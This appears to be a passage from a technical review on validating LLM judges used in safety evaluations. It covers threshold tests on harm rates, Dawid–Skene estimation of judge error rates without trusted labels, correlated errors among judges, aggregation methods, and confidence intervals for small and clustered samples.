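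Sometimes the evaluator needs to decide whether a model's harm rate is below a limit, such as 2%, instead of estimating the rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen et al., 2026) shows how to do this with an imperfect judge. The evaluator calculates the flag rate expected if the harm rate were exactly at the limit, which is (1 − specificity) + J × limit, and subtracts a margin for chance. The model passes if its flag rate is below the result. For a 5% risk of wrongly passing a model at the limit, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, where the standard error accounts for both the number of verdicts and the uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

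Suppose the judge in the running example flags 4% of 20,000 answers from a new model, and that its error rates on these answers are the same as on the 1,000 labelled answers.

| Limit on the harm rate | Flag rate expected at the limit | Flag rate needed to pass | Result at a flag rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.0% | below 6.0% | passes |
| 2% | 4.7% | below 3.7% | does not pass |

The model's estimated harm rate is 1.1%, but the test can't establish that the true rate is below 2%. About 90% of the variance that sets the margin of error comes from the estimated specificity, so collecting more verdicts would hardly narrow it.

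People could test whether the new model's harm rate is below 2% by reading 1,000 of its answers. They would expect to find about 11 harmful ones, which is few enough to show that the rate is below the limit (p ≈ 0.02). Feng and colleagues derive the condition under which the judge-based test is more powerful than a test on the same number of human labels. To meet this condition at a harm rate of 1.1% and a limit of 2%, a judge with a sensitivity of 80% would need a specificity of about 99.9%. Their main simulation used a much higher limit of 25%, with 100 human labels and 10,000 verdicts. In that simulation, tests that used good judges were more powerful than tests on human labels alone, although tests based on PPI were usually more powerful still.

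Feng and colleagues describe the risk of wrongly passing a model as strictly controlled, but their theorem allows an extra error that shrinks only as the numbers of verdicts, harmful labels and harmless labels grow. They acknowledge that the approximation may be poor for rare failures. The main danger is overestimating sensitivity. If the judge caught all five harmful answers in a validation sample, the formula would use a sensitivity of 1 with no allowance for error. If the true sensitivity were 0.5, a model with a harm rate of 8% would then pass a 5% limit more often than not.

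A cruder upper limit on the harm rate doesn't require the specificity. Correct flags make up a share of all answers equal to sensitivity × harm rate. That share can't exceed the flag rate, so the harm rate can't exceed the flag rate divided by the sensitivity. If the judge caught 40 of 50 harmful answers, its sensitivity is probably at least 0.68, which puts the harm rate of a model with a 4% flag rate below about 6%. This limit is loose because it treats every flag as correct, but it stays valid if the specificity changes. It still assumes that the judge is as sensitive to harmful answers from the new model.

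The evaluator also has to fix the number of human labels in advance or use a method designed for repeated checking. Stopping as soon as the model passes makes it more likely to pass by chance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 records each and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every record. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. A confidence sequence, which stays valid however often the evaluator checks, did so in 99.5% of them, but its intervals were wider.

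## Estimating judge accuracy without trusted labels

Unlike the corrections in the previous section, the Dawid–Skene model doesn't require reference labels. It estimates each judge's sensitivity and specificity from the pattern of agreement among several judges, assuming they make mistakes independently. Language models often make the same mistakes, and the estimates can then be badly wrong.

### An unseen true label and an error table for each rater

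In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) wanted to estimate the error rates of people who record facts about patients when nobody knows the true facts. In one of their examples, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery.

In their model, every item has a true label that nobody sees. Each rater has a fixed error table, which gives the probability of each verdict for each true label. For a judge that labels answers harmful or harmless, the table contains just the sensitivity, the specificity and their complements. The model also assumes conditional independence, which means that among answers with the same true label, one judge's mistake on an answer doesn't change the probability that another judge gets it wrong.

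Once the error rates are known, Bayes' rule turns a set of verdicts into a probability of harm. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, and 5% of answers are harmful. Two judges flag an answer and the third passes it. A harmful answer gets these verdicts with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128, and a harmless one with probability 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.00087. Multiplying by the prevalence of each class gives 0.0064 and 0.00083, so the probability of harm is 0.0064 / 0.00723, or 89%.

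| Judges that flag the answer | Probability that it is harmful |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05% |
| One of three | 5.6% |
| Two of three | 89% |
| All three | 99.9% |

If the two judges that flagged the answer are copies of each other, the second flag adds no information, and the evidence amounts to one flag and one pass. The two products become 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.008 and 0.95 × 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.028, and the probability of harm is 22%. An evaluator who assumed the judges were independent would estimate it at 89%.

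### Expectation–maximisation on three X-ray readers

In practice the error rates are unknown too. Expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates them together with the true labels. It starts with a guess, then alternates between using Bayes' rule to calculate the probable labels from the error rates and counting the judges' errors against those labels to update the error rates.

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) gives a real example with a prevalence of about 5%. Three readers checked chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lung lining. The last column below shows the result of the first expectation step.

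| Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Men | Probability of thickening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 1,513 | 0.03% |
| no | no | yes | 21 | 10% |
| no | yes | no | 59 | 2% |
| yes | no | no | 23 | 10% |
| no | yes | yes | 11 | 90% |
| yes | no | yes | 19 | 98% |
| yes | yes | no | 12 | 90% |
| yes | yes | yes | 34 | 99.97% |

Walter and Irwig start from the majority opinion. At least two readers said "yes" for 76 men, so the starting prevalence is 4.5%. Reader 1 said "no" for 11 of those 76, which gives a sensitivity of 0.855, and "yes" for 23 of the other 1,616, which gives a false-positive rate of 0.0142.

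The expectation step applies Bayes' rule to each row. For the 23 men to whom only reader 1 said "yes", the two products are 0.045 × 0.855 × 0.25 × 0.158 = 0.0015 with thickening and 0.955 × 0.0142 × 0.963 × 0.987 = 0.0129 without. The probability of thickening is therefore about 10%.

The maximisation step repeats the count, weighting each man by these probabilities. Each of the 23 men now counts as about a tenth of a man with thickening and nine tenths of a man without. The fractions add up to 79.7 men with thickening, and reader 1 said "yes" for 65.8 of them, so reader 1's sensitivity falls to 0.826. The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

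| | Majority vote | After one iteration | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 4.5% | 4.7% | 5.4% |
| Sensitivity, reader 1 | 0.855 | 0.826 | 0.765 |
| Sensitivity, reader 2 | 0.750 | 0.703 | 0.644 |
| Sensitivity, reader 3 | 0.842 | 0.812 | 0.749 |

The specificities change little, ending between 0.965 and 0.990. Majority vote overstates the readers' sensitivity because it doesn't count cases that two of them miss. The final estimates imply about 91 men with thickening instead of 76.

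Dawid and Skene describe EM as a "slow but sure" way to reach the maximum-likelihood estimates. It can still stop at a local maximum, so it is worth running from several starting points.

The estimates are also imprecise. Walter and Irwig report a standard error of 2.3 percentage points for the prevalence and 11 to 17 points for the sensitivities. Knowing each man's true condition would have reduced the standard error of the prevalence to about 0.55 points. Reaching that precision without knowing it would take about 17 times as many men.

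### Why the model needs three raters

Two raters are not enough to estimate a judge's accuracy without trusted labels. The running example has two, the judge and the person who supplied the reference labels, and each of the following explanations fits its four counts exactly.

| Explanation | Prevalence | Person's sensitivity and specificity | Judge's sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
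| The person is always right | 5% | 1 and 1 | 0.80 and 0.968 |
| The judge is always right | 7% | 0.57 and 0.989 | 1 and 1 |
| Neither wrongly flags a harmless answer | 8.75% | 0.57 and 1 | 0.80 and 1 |
| Neither misses a harmful answer | 4.0% | 1 and 0.989 | 1 and 0.968 |

If both raters do better than chance and err independently, any prevalence from 4.0% to 8.75% fits the table equally well. The model has five unknowns (the prevalence and two error rates for each rater), but only three of the table's four cells can vary freely because they must add up to 1,000. More answers with the same proportions wouldn't narrow the range.

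Walter and Irwig count 2R + 1 unknowns and 2^R − 1 free cells for R raters, so three raters have seven of each. Solving for the unknowns starts with pairs of raters. If the raters err independently, the share of answers that A and B both flag exceeds the share expected by chance by p(1 − p) × J(A) × J(B), where p is the prevalence and J is Youden's J. Multiplying the excess for A and B by the excess for A and C, then dividing by the excess for B and C, leaves p(1 − p) × J(A)². The share of answers that all three flag then determines p, and each rater's flag rate determines the remaining unknowns.

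With exactly three raters, no degrees of freedom remain to test whether they err independently. Four raters give 15 free cells for nine unknowns, which leaves six degrees of freedom for a goodness-of-fit test. Walter and Irwig warn that the test may have low power, and that a poor fit can have causes other than shared errors.

Even with enough raters, the verdicts alone don't determine which of the two classes is which. A prevalence of 5%, a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.968 predict the same verdicts as a prevalence of 95%, a sensitivity of 0.032 and a specificity of 0.20. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) removes the ambiguity by requiring J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) to be above zero. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) names the classes to maximize agreement with majority votes. Either rule works if the judges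 are better than chance.

*Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) proves that three raters are generally enough, apart from this swapping, but notes exceptions. Three are not enough if one rater's verdicts are unrelated to the truth, which in effect leaves only two raters, or if the sample contains no harmful answers. A sample with very few harmful answers comes close to the second exception.

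Two raters can be enough if they label answers from two populations with different prevalences. Walter and Irwig explain that this gives six free cells for six unknowns. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (2020) presents an R package for such models and traces the two-class case to Hui and Walter in 1980. An evaluator could have one model judge and one person label answers from two tested models. However, the method assumes that each rater's error rates are the same for both tested models, and the judges Fiedler tested had very different error rates on different models.

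### Adding human labels and priors

EM can start from a small set of human labels. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) combined the labels of two language models this way. It used 400 human labels to set the starting prevalences and error tables, and added a weak prior that favours accurate raters. But many error tables fit two raters' labels equally well, and EM will usually stop at one close to where it started. The estimates therefore depend heavily on the 400 human labels, and counting each model's errors against those labels could have given the error rates directly.

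The evaluator can make better use of human labels by keeping them fixed as the true labels throughout the calculation. The judges' mistakes on the human-labelled answers then count in full in every maximisation step. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also starts from a small number of labels, and favours using them to calibrate all the judges rather than to pick a smaller panel.

If the human labels contain mistakes, the Dawid–Skene model can include the human labeller as another fallible rater. In the earlier example, where a labeller's false alarms lowered the judge's measured sensitivity, the model would recover the true value of 0.80 if there were enough answers and a second judge, and if all three raters made their mistakes independently.

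If the two judges share their mistakes, the model will count their disagreements with the person as the person's errors. Suppose the evaluator adds an exact copy of the judge to the running example as a third rater. The model then fits the data perfectly by treating the judge as always right. It estimates a prevalence of 7%, a sensitivity and specificity of 1 for the judge and its copy, and a sensitivity of 0.57 for the person, although the person was right about every answer. Walter and Irwig warn that shared mistakes make raters look too accurate and can make a rater who doesn't share them look unskilled. They note that their own readers 1 and 3 may look better than reader 2 for this reason.

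Two judges can outvote the person whose labels were supposed to check them, unless a prior limits that person's error rates to plausible values.

### How independent the judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on natural language inference, where the judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli sampled 1,000 items from each of three datasets, including items on which people agreed and items on which they didn't. Each item had labels from 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct.

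For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors and converted the average into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × average correlation],

where k is the number of judges. On the main dataset, MNLI, the average correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. The other two datasets gave 2.35 and 2.48.

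All nine judges were right on 290 of the 1,000 MNLI items and all nine were wrong on 51. Independent judges with the same accuracies would all be right on about 29 items and would almost never all be wrong. All nine gave the same verdict on 319 items, and that verdict was wrong 9.1% of the time. If the judges were independent, a unanimous verdict would be wrong about 0.02% of the time.

Differences in item difficulty make judges' errors coincide, but they explained little of the result. Kohli simulated independent judges whose accuracy varied with how much people disagreed about an item. The simulated judges' majority vote was right on 94% of items, while the real panel was right on 72%. Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro,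 at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that judges' errors were similarly correlated on 300 pairs of answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of human safety preferences. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.60, which makes the three worth 1.37 independent votes. The judges were right on 71% of pairs on average, and their majority vote was right on 68%, counting any ties as wrong. A panel of 11 that mixed frontier judges with weaker open-weight ones was worth 3.11 independent votes and was right on 71% of pairs.

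Part of the measured correlation between judges' errors may come from mistakes in the reference labels, since every judge that is right about a mislabelled item appears to be wrong. Suppose three independent judges are each right on 96% of items, but 4% of the reference labels are wrong. Their measured accuracy will be 92%, and their errors will appear to correlate at 0.46. On RewardBench, a preference benchmark, Hossain and colleagues report 92% accuracy and an error correlation of 0.56 for their three frontier judges. They found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation, but they tested this on the ten weaker judges, whose many real errors would mask the effect.

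An overall error correlation is also an imperfect test of the Dawid–Skene assumption that judges' errors are independent within each class. Suppose judges have a sensitivity of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.99, and 5% of answers are harmful. Most of their errors will fall on the few harmful answers, so their errors will have an overall correlation of 0.34 even if they are independent within each class. Nine such judges would appear to provide only 2.4 effective votes. An evaluator should therefore calculate the correlation separately for harmful and harmless answers. Kohli did this for the three classes in MNLI and still found only 1.85 to 2.40 effective votes.

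The number of effective votes doesn't predict how accurate a panel will be. Hossain and colleagues stress that it describes only how much the average error rate varies from sample to sample. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling product data, a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations had about 2.6 effective votes, yet it beat every individual judge. Kohli's panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 percentage points, though identifying that member requires trusted labels.

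### Dawid–Skene compared with simple votes and averages

When judges are this dependent, the Dawid–Skene model sometimes labels items better than a majority vote and sometimes much worse. Kohli compared the two methods on the nine-judge panel, and Zhao, Shin and colleagues compared them in *CARE* (2026) using 11 to 20 smaller language models.

| Data | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (Kohli) | 72.0% | 70.7% |
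| SNLI, the same task (Kohli) | 77.7% | 77.6% |
| AlphaNLI, choosing an explanation (Kohli) | 88.7% | 89.5% |
| RewardBench, preferences (Kohli) | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| CivilComments, toxicity (Zhao, Shin and colleagues) | 69.1% | 73.5% |
| PKU-SAFER, safety preferences (Zhao, Shin and colleagues) | 69.8% | 54.8% |

On PKU-SAFER, the model did little better than chance at choosing between the two answers. This may be because many of the judges shared a preference unrelated to safety, and the model treated those judges as the accurate ones. Without trusted labels, an evaluator couldn't have known in advance that the method would help on one safety dataset and fail on the other.

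Small samples cause a separate problem when judges give scores instead of yes-or-no labels. On a five-point scale, each judge's error table has 25 cells, so five judges have 125. With only 50 answers, 86% of those cells had fewer than five observations (Ahn, 2026). *AGORA*, the paper that reports this figure, instead uses item response theory, which test designers use to estimate students' ability and the properties of exam questions together. It places each answer on a continuous quality scale and gives each judge five parameters, one for how sharply its scores rise with quality and four for the cutoffs between scores. Five judges then need only 25 parameters.

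Ahn tested five judges on news summaries, dialogue responses and translations, and measured the rank correlation between the combined scores and human ratings.

| | Summaries: all 1,600 | Summaries: 50 | Dialogue: all 360 | Dialogue: 50 | Translations: all 19,725 | Translations: 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.521 | 0.526 | 0.672 | 0.668 | 0.416 | 0.402 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.555 | 0.529 | 0.695 | 0.678 | 0.423 | 0.399 |
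| AGORA | 0.556 | 0.550 | 0.705 | 0.696 | 0.426 | 0.409 |

On the full datasets, Dawid–Skene clearly beat the average and nearly matched AGORA. With 50 answers, most of Dawid–Skene's advantage over the average disappeared. Ahn also drew 30 random panels of five judges. With 50 answers, Dawid–Skene's mean result across these panels was worse than the plain average's on all three datasets, while AGORA's was 0.000 to 0.008 better. AGORA's advantage was largest when the judges differed greatly in quality. When Ahn added up to eight judges that scored at random, AGORA's correlation on summaries stayed at least 0.54, while the average fell from 0.536 to 0.436 and Dawid–Skene from 0.533 to 0.469.

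These results provide little evidence about yes-or-no safety labels. With two labels, AGORA has two parameters per judge (a slope and a cutoff), the same number as Dawid–Skene, so it loses the advantage of having fewer parameters. The main limit is then the number of harmful answers. At a prevalence of 5%, a sample of 50 contains only two or three, too few for any method to estimate a judge's sensitivity well.

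AGORA usefully relaxes the independence assumption by placing answer quality on a continuous scale. Unlike two classes, this scale can represent borderline answers, on which judges tend to err together. AGORA still assumes that judges are independent given an answer's quality, and Ahn leaves models of other dependence to future work.

### Models that allow judges to share errors

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses an Ising model to account for dependence between judges. If judges are assumed to be independent, each flag adds a fixed weight to the log-odds that an answer is harmful. The Ising model also adds a positive or negative weight for each pair of judges that flag the same answer. If two judges often flag the same harmless answers, the pair's weight is negative, so their flags together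 count for less than the sum of their individual weights.

When pairs of judges are linked equally strongly in both classes, the pair weights cancel and the result is again a weighted vote, but with different weights. When the links differ between classes, the amount of agreement helps identify the class. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove this with an extreme case in which every judge flags half of the answers in each class, so a single judge's vote doesn't help tell the classes apart, but the judges tend to vote together in only one class. A method that assumes independence cannot distinguish the classes however many judges there are, while a rule based on the size of the majority approaches perfect accuracy as judges are added.

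They then tested six judges on three real tasks without giving the models any true labels.

| Task | Simple majority | Weighted vote assuming independence | Ising, same links in both classes | Ising, different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Summaries | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The gains are substantial, but the toxicity data were easier for such a model than most safety evaluations would be. The researchers drew equal numbers of comments from four levels of toxicity, so about half were toxic. At a prevalence of 5%, the 3,000 training comments would include only about 150 harmful ones, and with six judges the most flexible model has 21 parameters to estimate for each class. That model also needs at least five judges, because with fewer there are more unknowns than free cells.

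CARE, a method from Zhao, Shin and colleagues, assumes that judges' scores depend on the answer's true quality and on hidden confounders such as its length. It first separates direct links between particular judges from factors that affect many judges at once. It then treats the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality and the others as confounders. On CivilComments, the better of its two versions reached 77.8%, against 73.5% for Dawid–Skene. On PKU-SAFER it reached 73.1%, slightly below the 73.5% of MACE, an older method that models raters as sometimes guessing.

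CARE's default rule for choosing which factor represents quality fails if the judges' strongest shared tendency is a bias. Zhao, Shin and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings to identify the right factor when this is a risk. The risk is common in safety evaluations, because judges may react more consistently to a mention of weapons than to actual harm.

Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest checking whether judges still agree more than the independence model predicts, after allowing for uncertainty about the true labels, before choosing a more complex model. With four or more judges, an evaluator can fit the Dawid–Skene model and compare the predicted and observed number of joint flags for each pair. If one pair has many more joint flags than predicted, this suggests that the two judges share errors.

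A small overall correlation can hide a group of judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference labels on selected pairs of answers, most of which had strong support from judges that tend to favour an answer for its position. Reversing 20% of the labels raised the apparent number of effective votes from 3.4 to 6.0, even though the majority was wrong more often. They recommend using about 100 trusted labels to choose how to combine the votes. For a harm found in 5% of answers, 100 random labels would include only about five harmful answers, which is too few to show which judges miss the same ones.

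### When every judge has the same blind spot

A Dawid–Skene model divides the answers into the unseen classes that best explain the judges' agreement. The calculation doesn't require those classes to match what people mean by harm.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are harmful, but 10 of them contain a subtle kind of harm that no judge recognises. Three judges all flag the other 40, and each also flags its own random 3% of the harmless answers. Each judge's true sensitivity is therefore 0.80. But the 10 subtle answers get almost the same verdicts as harmless ones, so the model puts them in the harmless class. It estimates a prevalence of about 4% and a sensitivity of about 1 for every judge. Correcting the harm rate with these error rates would give the same 4%.

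When judges share false alarms, the statistical model will overestimate both the prevalence of harmful responses and the judges' specificity. For example, if every judge flags refusals that mention weapons, as OpenAI's moderation classifier did, the model will count those refusals as harmful.

Adding judges with the same blind spot makes the estimates more precise but no more accurate. A goodness-of-fit test won't reveal the problem, because a model that mistakes the judges' shared errors for correct answers still fits the verdicts well. A more varied panel helps only if some of its judges recognise the harm that the others miss. *aipsy-judge* (2026), a paper on judging the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that a varied panel reduces random variation but doesn't remove bias when the judges are all biased in the same direction. A model fitted only to the verdicts in *A Coin Flip for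 Safety* would have produced high accuracy estimates for the judges on the requests where they were nearly unanimous but wrong.

Finding such a blind spot requires labels from outside the panel, so people have to read answers that every judge passed. In the example, about 1.1% of those answers are harmful. In a larger evaluation with the same proportions, people would have to label a random sample of about 260 of them for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful answer.

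## Confidence intervals, subgroups and repeated runs

A validation uses one sample of answers, one run of the judge and one wording of its instructions, and changing any of these would change the figures. When harm is rare, chance affects the judge's measured sensitivity far more than its observed agreement. A sample that is large enough overall is often too small for any single category of harm.

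### Precision depends on the number of harmful answers

The judge in the running example caught 40 of 50 harmful answers, but its true sensitivity could easily be higher or lower than 0.80. The textbook 95% confidence interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, which works badly for small counts. For 8 successes in 10 it runs from 0.55 to 1.05, and for 10 in 10 it has no width at all. The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors. For x successes in n trials, it is

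(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √[x(n − x)/n + 0.96].

The table compares the running example with a sample of 200 answers that has the same proportions.

| | Estimate | 95% interval, 1,000 answers | 95% interval, 200 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 0.96 | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.93 to 0.99 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.89 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
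| Precision | 0.57 | 0.45 to 0.68 | 0.33 to 0.79 |

The smaller sample contains only 10 harmful answers, and the judge catches 8 of them, so the judge's true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.5 to nearly 1. Estimating a sensitivity of 0.80 to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 harmful answers. Finding that many requires about 5,000 randomly chosen answers if 5% of answers are harmful, and 25,000 if 1% are.

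Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval on simulated evaluations with 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval came close to its stated coverage at every size, and so did a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all scores as equally likely. In the paper's full title, they advise against the textbook method for "fewer than a few hundred datapoints". Sensitivity is calculated only from the harmful answers, so a validation sample of 1,000 answers, 50 of them harmful, provides only 50 datapoints for estimating it.

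Overlapping intervals don't show that two judges are equally good. Suppose a second judge catches 46 of the same 50 harmful answers, including all 40 that the first judge caught. Its interval, 0.81 to 0.97, overlaps with the first judge's. But the judges differ on only six harmful answers, and the second is right on all six. If they were equally sensitive, one judge or the other would be right on all six by chance only about 3% of the time.

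### Resampling whole prompts

Kappa, alpha and Youden's J aren't simple proportions, so the Wilson formula doesn't apply to them. Evaluators usually use the bootstrap instead. They draw 1,000 answers at random from the 1,000 in the sample, with replacement, so some answers appear more than once and others not at all. They recalculate the coefficient on the drawn answers, repeat both steps a thousand times or more, and take the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. For the running example, this gives an interval for kappa of roughly 0.54 to 0.75.

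The bootstrap interval for sensitivity is unreliable when a sample contains few harmful answers, because the bootstrap only redraws answers already in the sample. If the judge caught all five harmful answers in a sample, it catches all of them in every resample, so the bootstrap interval runs from 1 to 1, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.57 to 1. If the sample has only three harmful answers, about 5% of resamples contain none, and sensitivity is undefined in those resamples.

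Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in small samples, for both F1 and simple scores. For F1, they recommend adding one to each of the four counts in the table, drawing many random sets of proportions from the Dirichlet distribution with those counts, and calculating F1 for each set. The same draws would give an interval for kappa or J. But when there are only a few harmful answers, the added counts noticeably affect the result.

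Both methods assume that the answers are independent, but safety evaluations often collect many answers to the same prompt. If the judge misinterprets a prompt, it may get most of those answers wrong. Suppose the 50 harmful answers in the running example came from 10 prompts with five answers each, and the judge caught either all five or none for each prompt. Its 40 successes in 50 answers would then count as only 8 successes in 10 prompts, and the right interval would be 0.49 to 0.94.

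If each prompt has m answers and the errors on those answers have a correlation of ρ, the effective sample size is about the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. *A Coin Flip for Safety* has more than 6,400 human labels but 100 requests, or about 65 labels per request. With a correlation of 0.1, those labels would be equivalent to roughly 900 independent ones.

The bootstrap can account for correlation between answers to the same prompt by resampling whole prompts, with all their answers, instead of single answers. For conversations, the evaluator resamples whole conversations instead of single turns. Rao and Callison-Burch give the same advice for judges that check each answer against several criteria, because one misreading can affect all the verdicts on that answer.

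Treating verdicts as independent can make a confidence interval much too narrow when many of them come from the same questions. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) measured a judge that made 85 errors in 1,800 verdicts, or 4.7%. Treating the verdicts as independent would give an interval of 3.8% to 5.8%. Zhu resampled the 13 underlying questions instead and got 2.6% to 6.9%, which is more than twice as wide. Even that interval may be too narrow, because in Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Since verdicts on the same question tend to be correlated, adding questions improves the estimate more than adding answers to the same questions.

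### Intervals for alpha and Fleiss' kappa

*Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) tested confidence intervals for Krippendorff's alpha and Fleiss' kappa on simulated ratings. The 81 scenarios had 50, 100 or 200 items, three to ten raters and two to five categories, with true agreement between 0.40 and 0.93. The usual formula for Fleiss' kappa gave intervals that missed the true value far too often, even with 1,000 items in further tests. The formula's standard error is correct only if the true kappa is zero, which is rarely the case of interest.

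Bootstrapping whole items, with all their ratings, gave coverage close to 95% for both coefficients, especially with 200 items. Krippendorff's own bootstrap, which Hayes's add-ons for SPSS and SAS use, did much worse. It draws pairs of labels without regard to which item they came from and keeps expected disagreement fixed. With 100 items, its 95% intervals typically contained the true value only about 60% of the time.

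When half of the ratings were missing at random, alpha's intervals still had coverage of about 94%. Computing Fleiss' kappa required dropping every item with a missing rating, and the coverage of its intervals fell below 50%.

Zapf and colleagues didn't simulate strongly uneven categories, so their results don't show that the bootstrap works when 5% of answers are harmful. One of their real examples suggests how wide the intervals can be. Four pathologists classified 50 breast cancer biopsies by oestrogen receptor status, with an observed agreement of 96% and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.88. The formula gave an interval of 0.76 to 0.99, and the bootstrap gave 0.65 to 1.00.

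### What a pooled coefficient hides

A judge can fail completely in one language or harm category without much effect on its overall figures. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 answers in the running example are in Hindi and the rest are in English.

| | English | Hindi | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers flagged | 39 of 42 | 1 of 8 | 40 of 50 |
| Harmless answers flagged | 27 of 858 | 3 of 92 | 30 of 950 |
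| Observed agreement | 96.7% | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Kappa | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.65 |

The judge misses nearly all harm in Hindi, but the pooled kappa is only slightly lower than the kappa for English. The Hindi sample has only eight harmful answers, but they are enough to establish this failure, because the Wilson interval for sensitivity is 0.02 to 0.47 in Hindi, compared with 0.81 to 0.98 in English.

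Averaging the two kappas gives 0.41, which makes the problem easier to see because the small group counts as much as the large one. But the average can also be low when nothing is wrong. In an earlier example, a judge had a kappa of 0.79 on fraud, where 20% of answers were harmful, and 0.31 on weapons, where 1% were, although it was equally accurate on both. The average is 0.55. If the two categories are the same size, the pooled kappa is 0.75, because the pooled sample has a prevalence of 10.5%. A gap between the pooled and average kappas is therefore a reason to check sensitivity and specificity in each category, but it doesn't by itself indicate a failure.

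For judges with several criteria, Rao and Callison-Burch describe a third option, which is to combine the verdicts on each answer into one overall verdict before calculating agreement. The resulting figure is the relevant one if the evaluation counts an answer as harmful when it violates any criterion. They recommend reporting all three figures when there are more than a few criteria. The bootstrap should match the option used, for example by resampling answers for the combined verdict.

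Model judges' agreement with humans varies by category. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two answers was safer, or whether they were equally safe, and compared the verdicts with the majority vote of three trained annotators. Overall agreement ranged from 62% to 71%. Every judge scored below 60% on self-harm, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material.

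Small differences between groups deserve more caution. In the translation study described earlier, Vishnubhotla and colleagues report that when six judges rated the safety of answers about violence, alpha was 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu, although the share of matching verdicts was almost the same (92% and 90%). Each language had only 56 answers and the paper gives no intervals, so the gap in alpha could be due to chance or to a slightly different mix of verdicts.

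Checking many groups also makes a false alarm more likely. If 50 harmful answers are spread evenly over ten categories, each has five. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 in every category has a 45% chance of missing at least three of the five in at least one category. A poor result in a category this small is a reason to collect more harmful answers there before drawing a conclusion.

### Consistency with itself and agreement with people

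Running a judge several times on the same answers shows how stable its verdicts are. Low stability limits how well the judge can agree with people. If the runs are independent and flag answers equally often, the correlation (phi) between a run and any reference labels can't exceed the square root of the correlation between two runs. A judge whose runs correlate at 0.33 can therefore reach at most about 0.57 with the labels. High stability doesn't guarantee agreement with people, since a judge that passes every answer is perfectly stable.

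Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found that some judges were both stable and biased. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges on three benchmarks, mostly about which of two answers was better. For 16 of the judges, they measured both agreement between repeated runs and bias towards an answer because of its position. Qwen 3 8B had the highest agreement between runs, at 0.992, but it favoured one position about 69% of the time. Its kappa with the correct labels on JudgeBench, a benchmark with objectively right answers, was only 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a milder version of the same problem.

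The study also shows that good agreement on one task may not carry over to another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench, where people's preferences are the reference, and the second-lowest on JudgeBench. Some of the reordering may be noise, because the kappas of judges ranked next to each other on MT-Bench differed by less than 0.01 on average.

The study's main figure, the gap of 33 to 41 percentage points between observed agreement and kappa on MT-Bench, needs correcting. When calculating observed agreement, Norman and colleagues left out comparisons that people had called a tie, but they apparently included them when calculating kappa. The best judge's observed agreement was 0.849. If chance agreement were a third, as they assume, adjusting for it would lower this to 0.77, but the judge's kappa was 0.51. Much of the gap therefore probably comes from the inconsistent handling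 of ties rather than from chance agreement.

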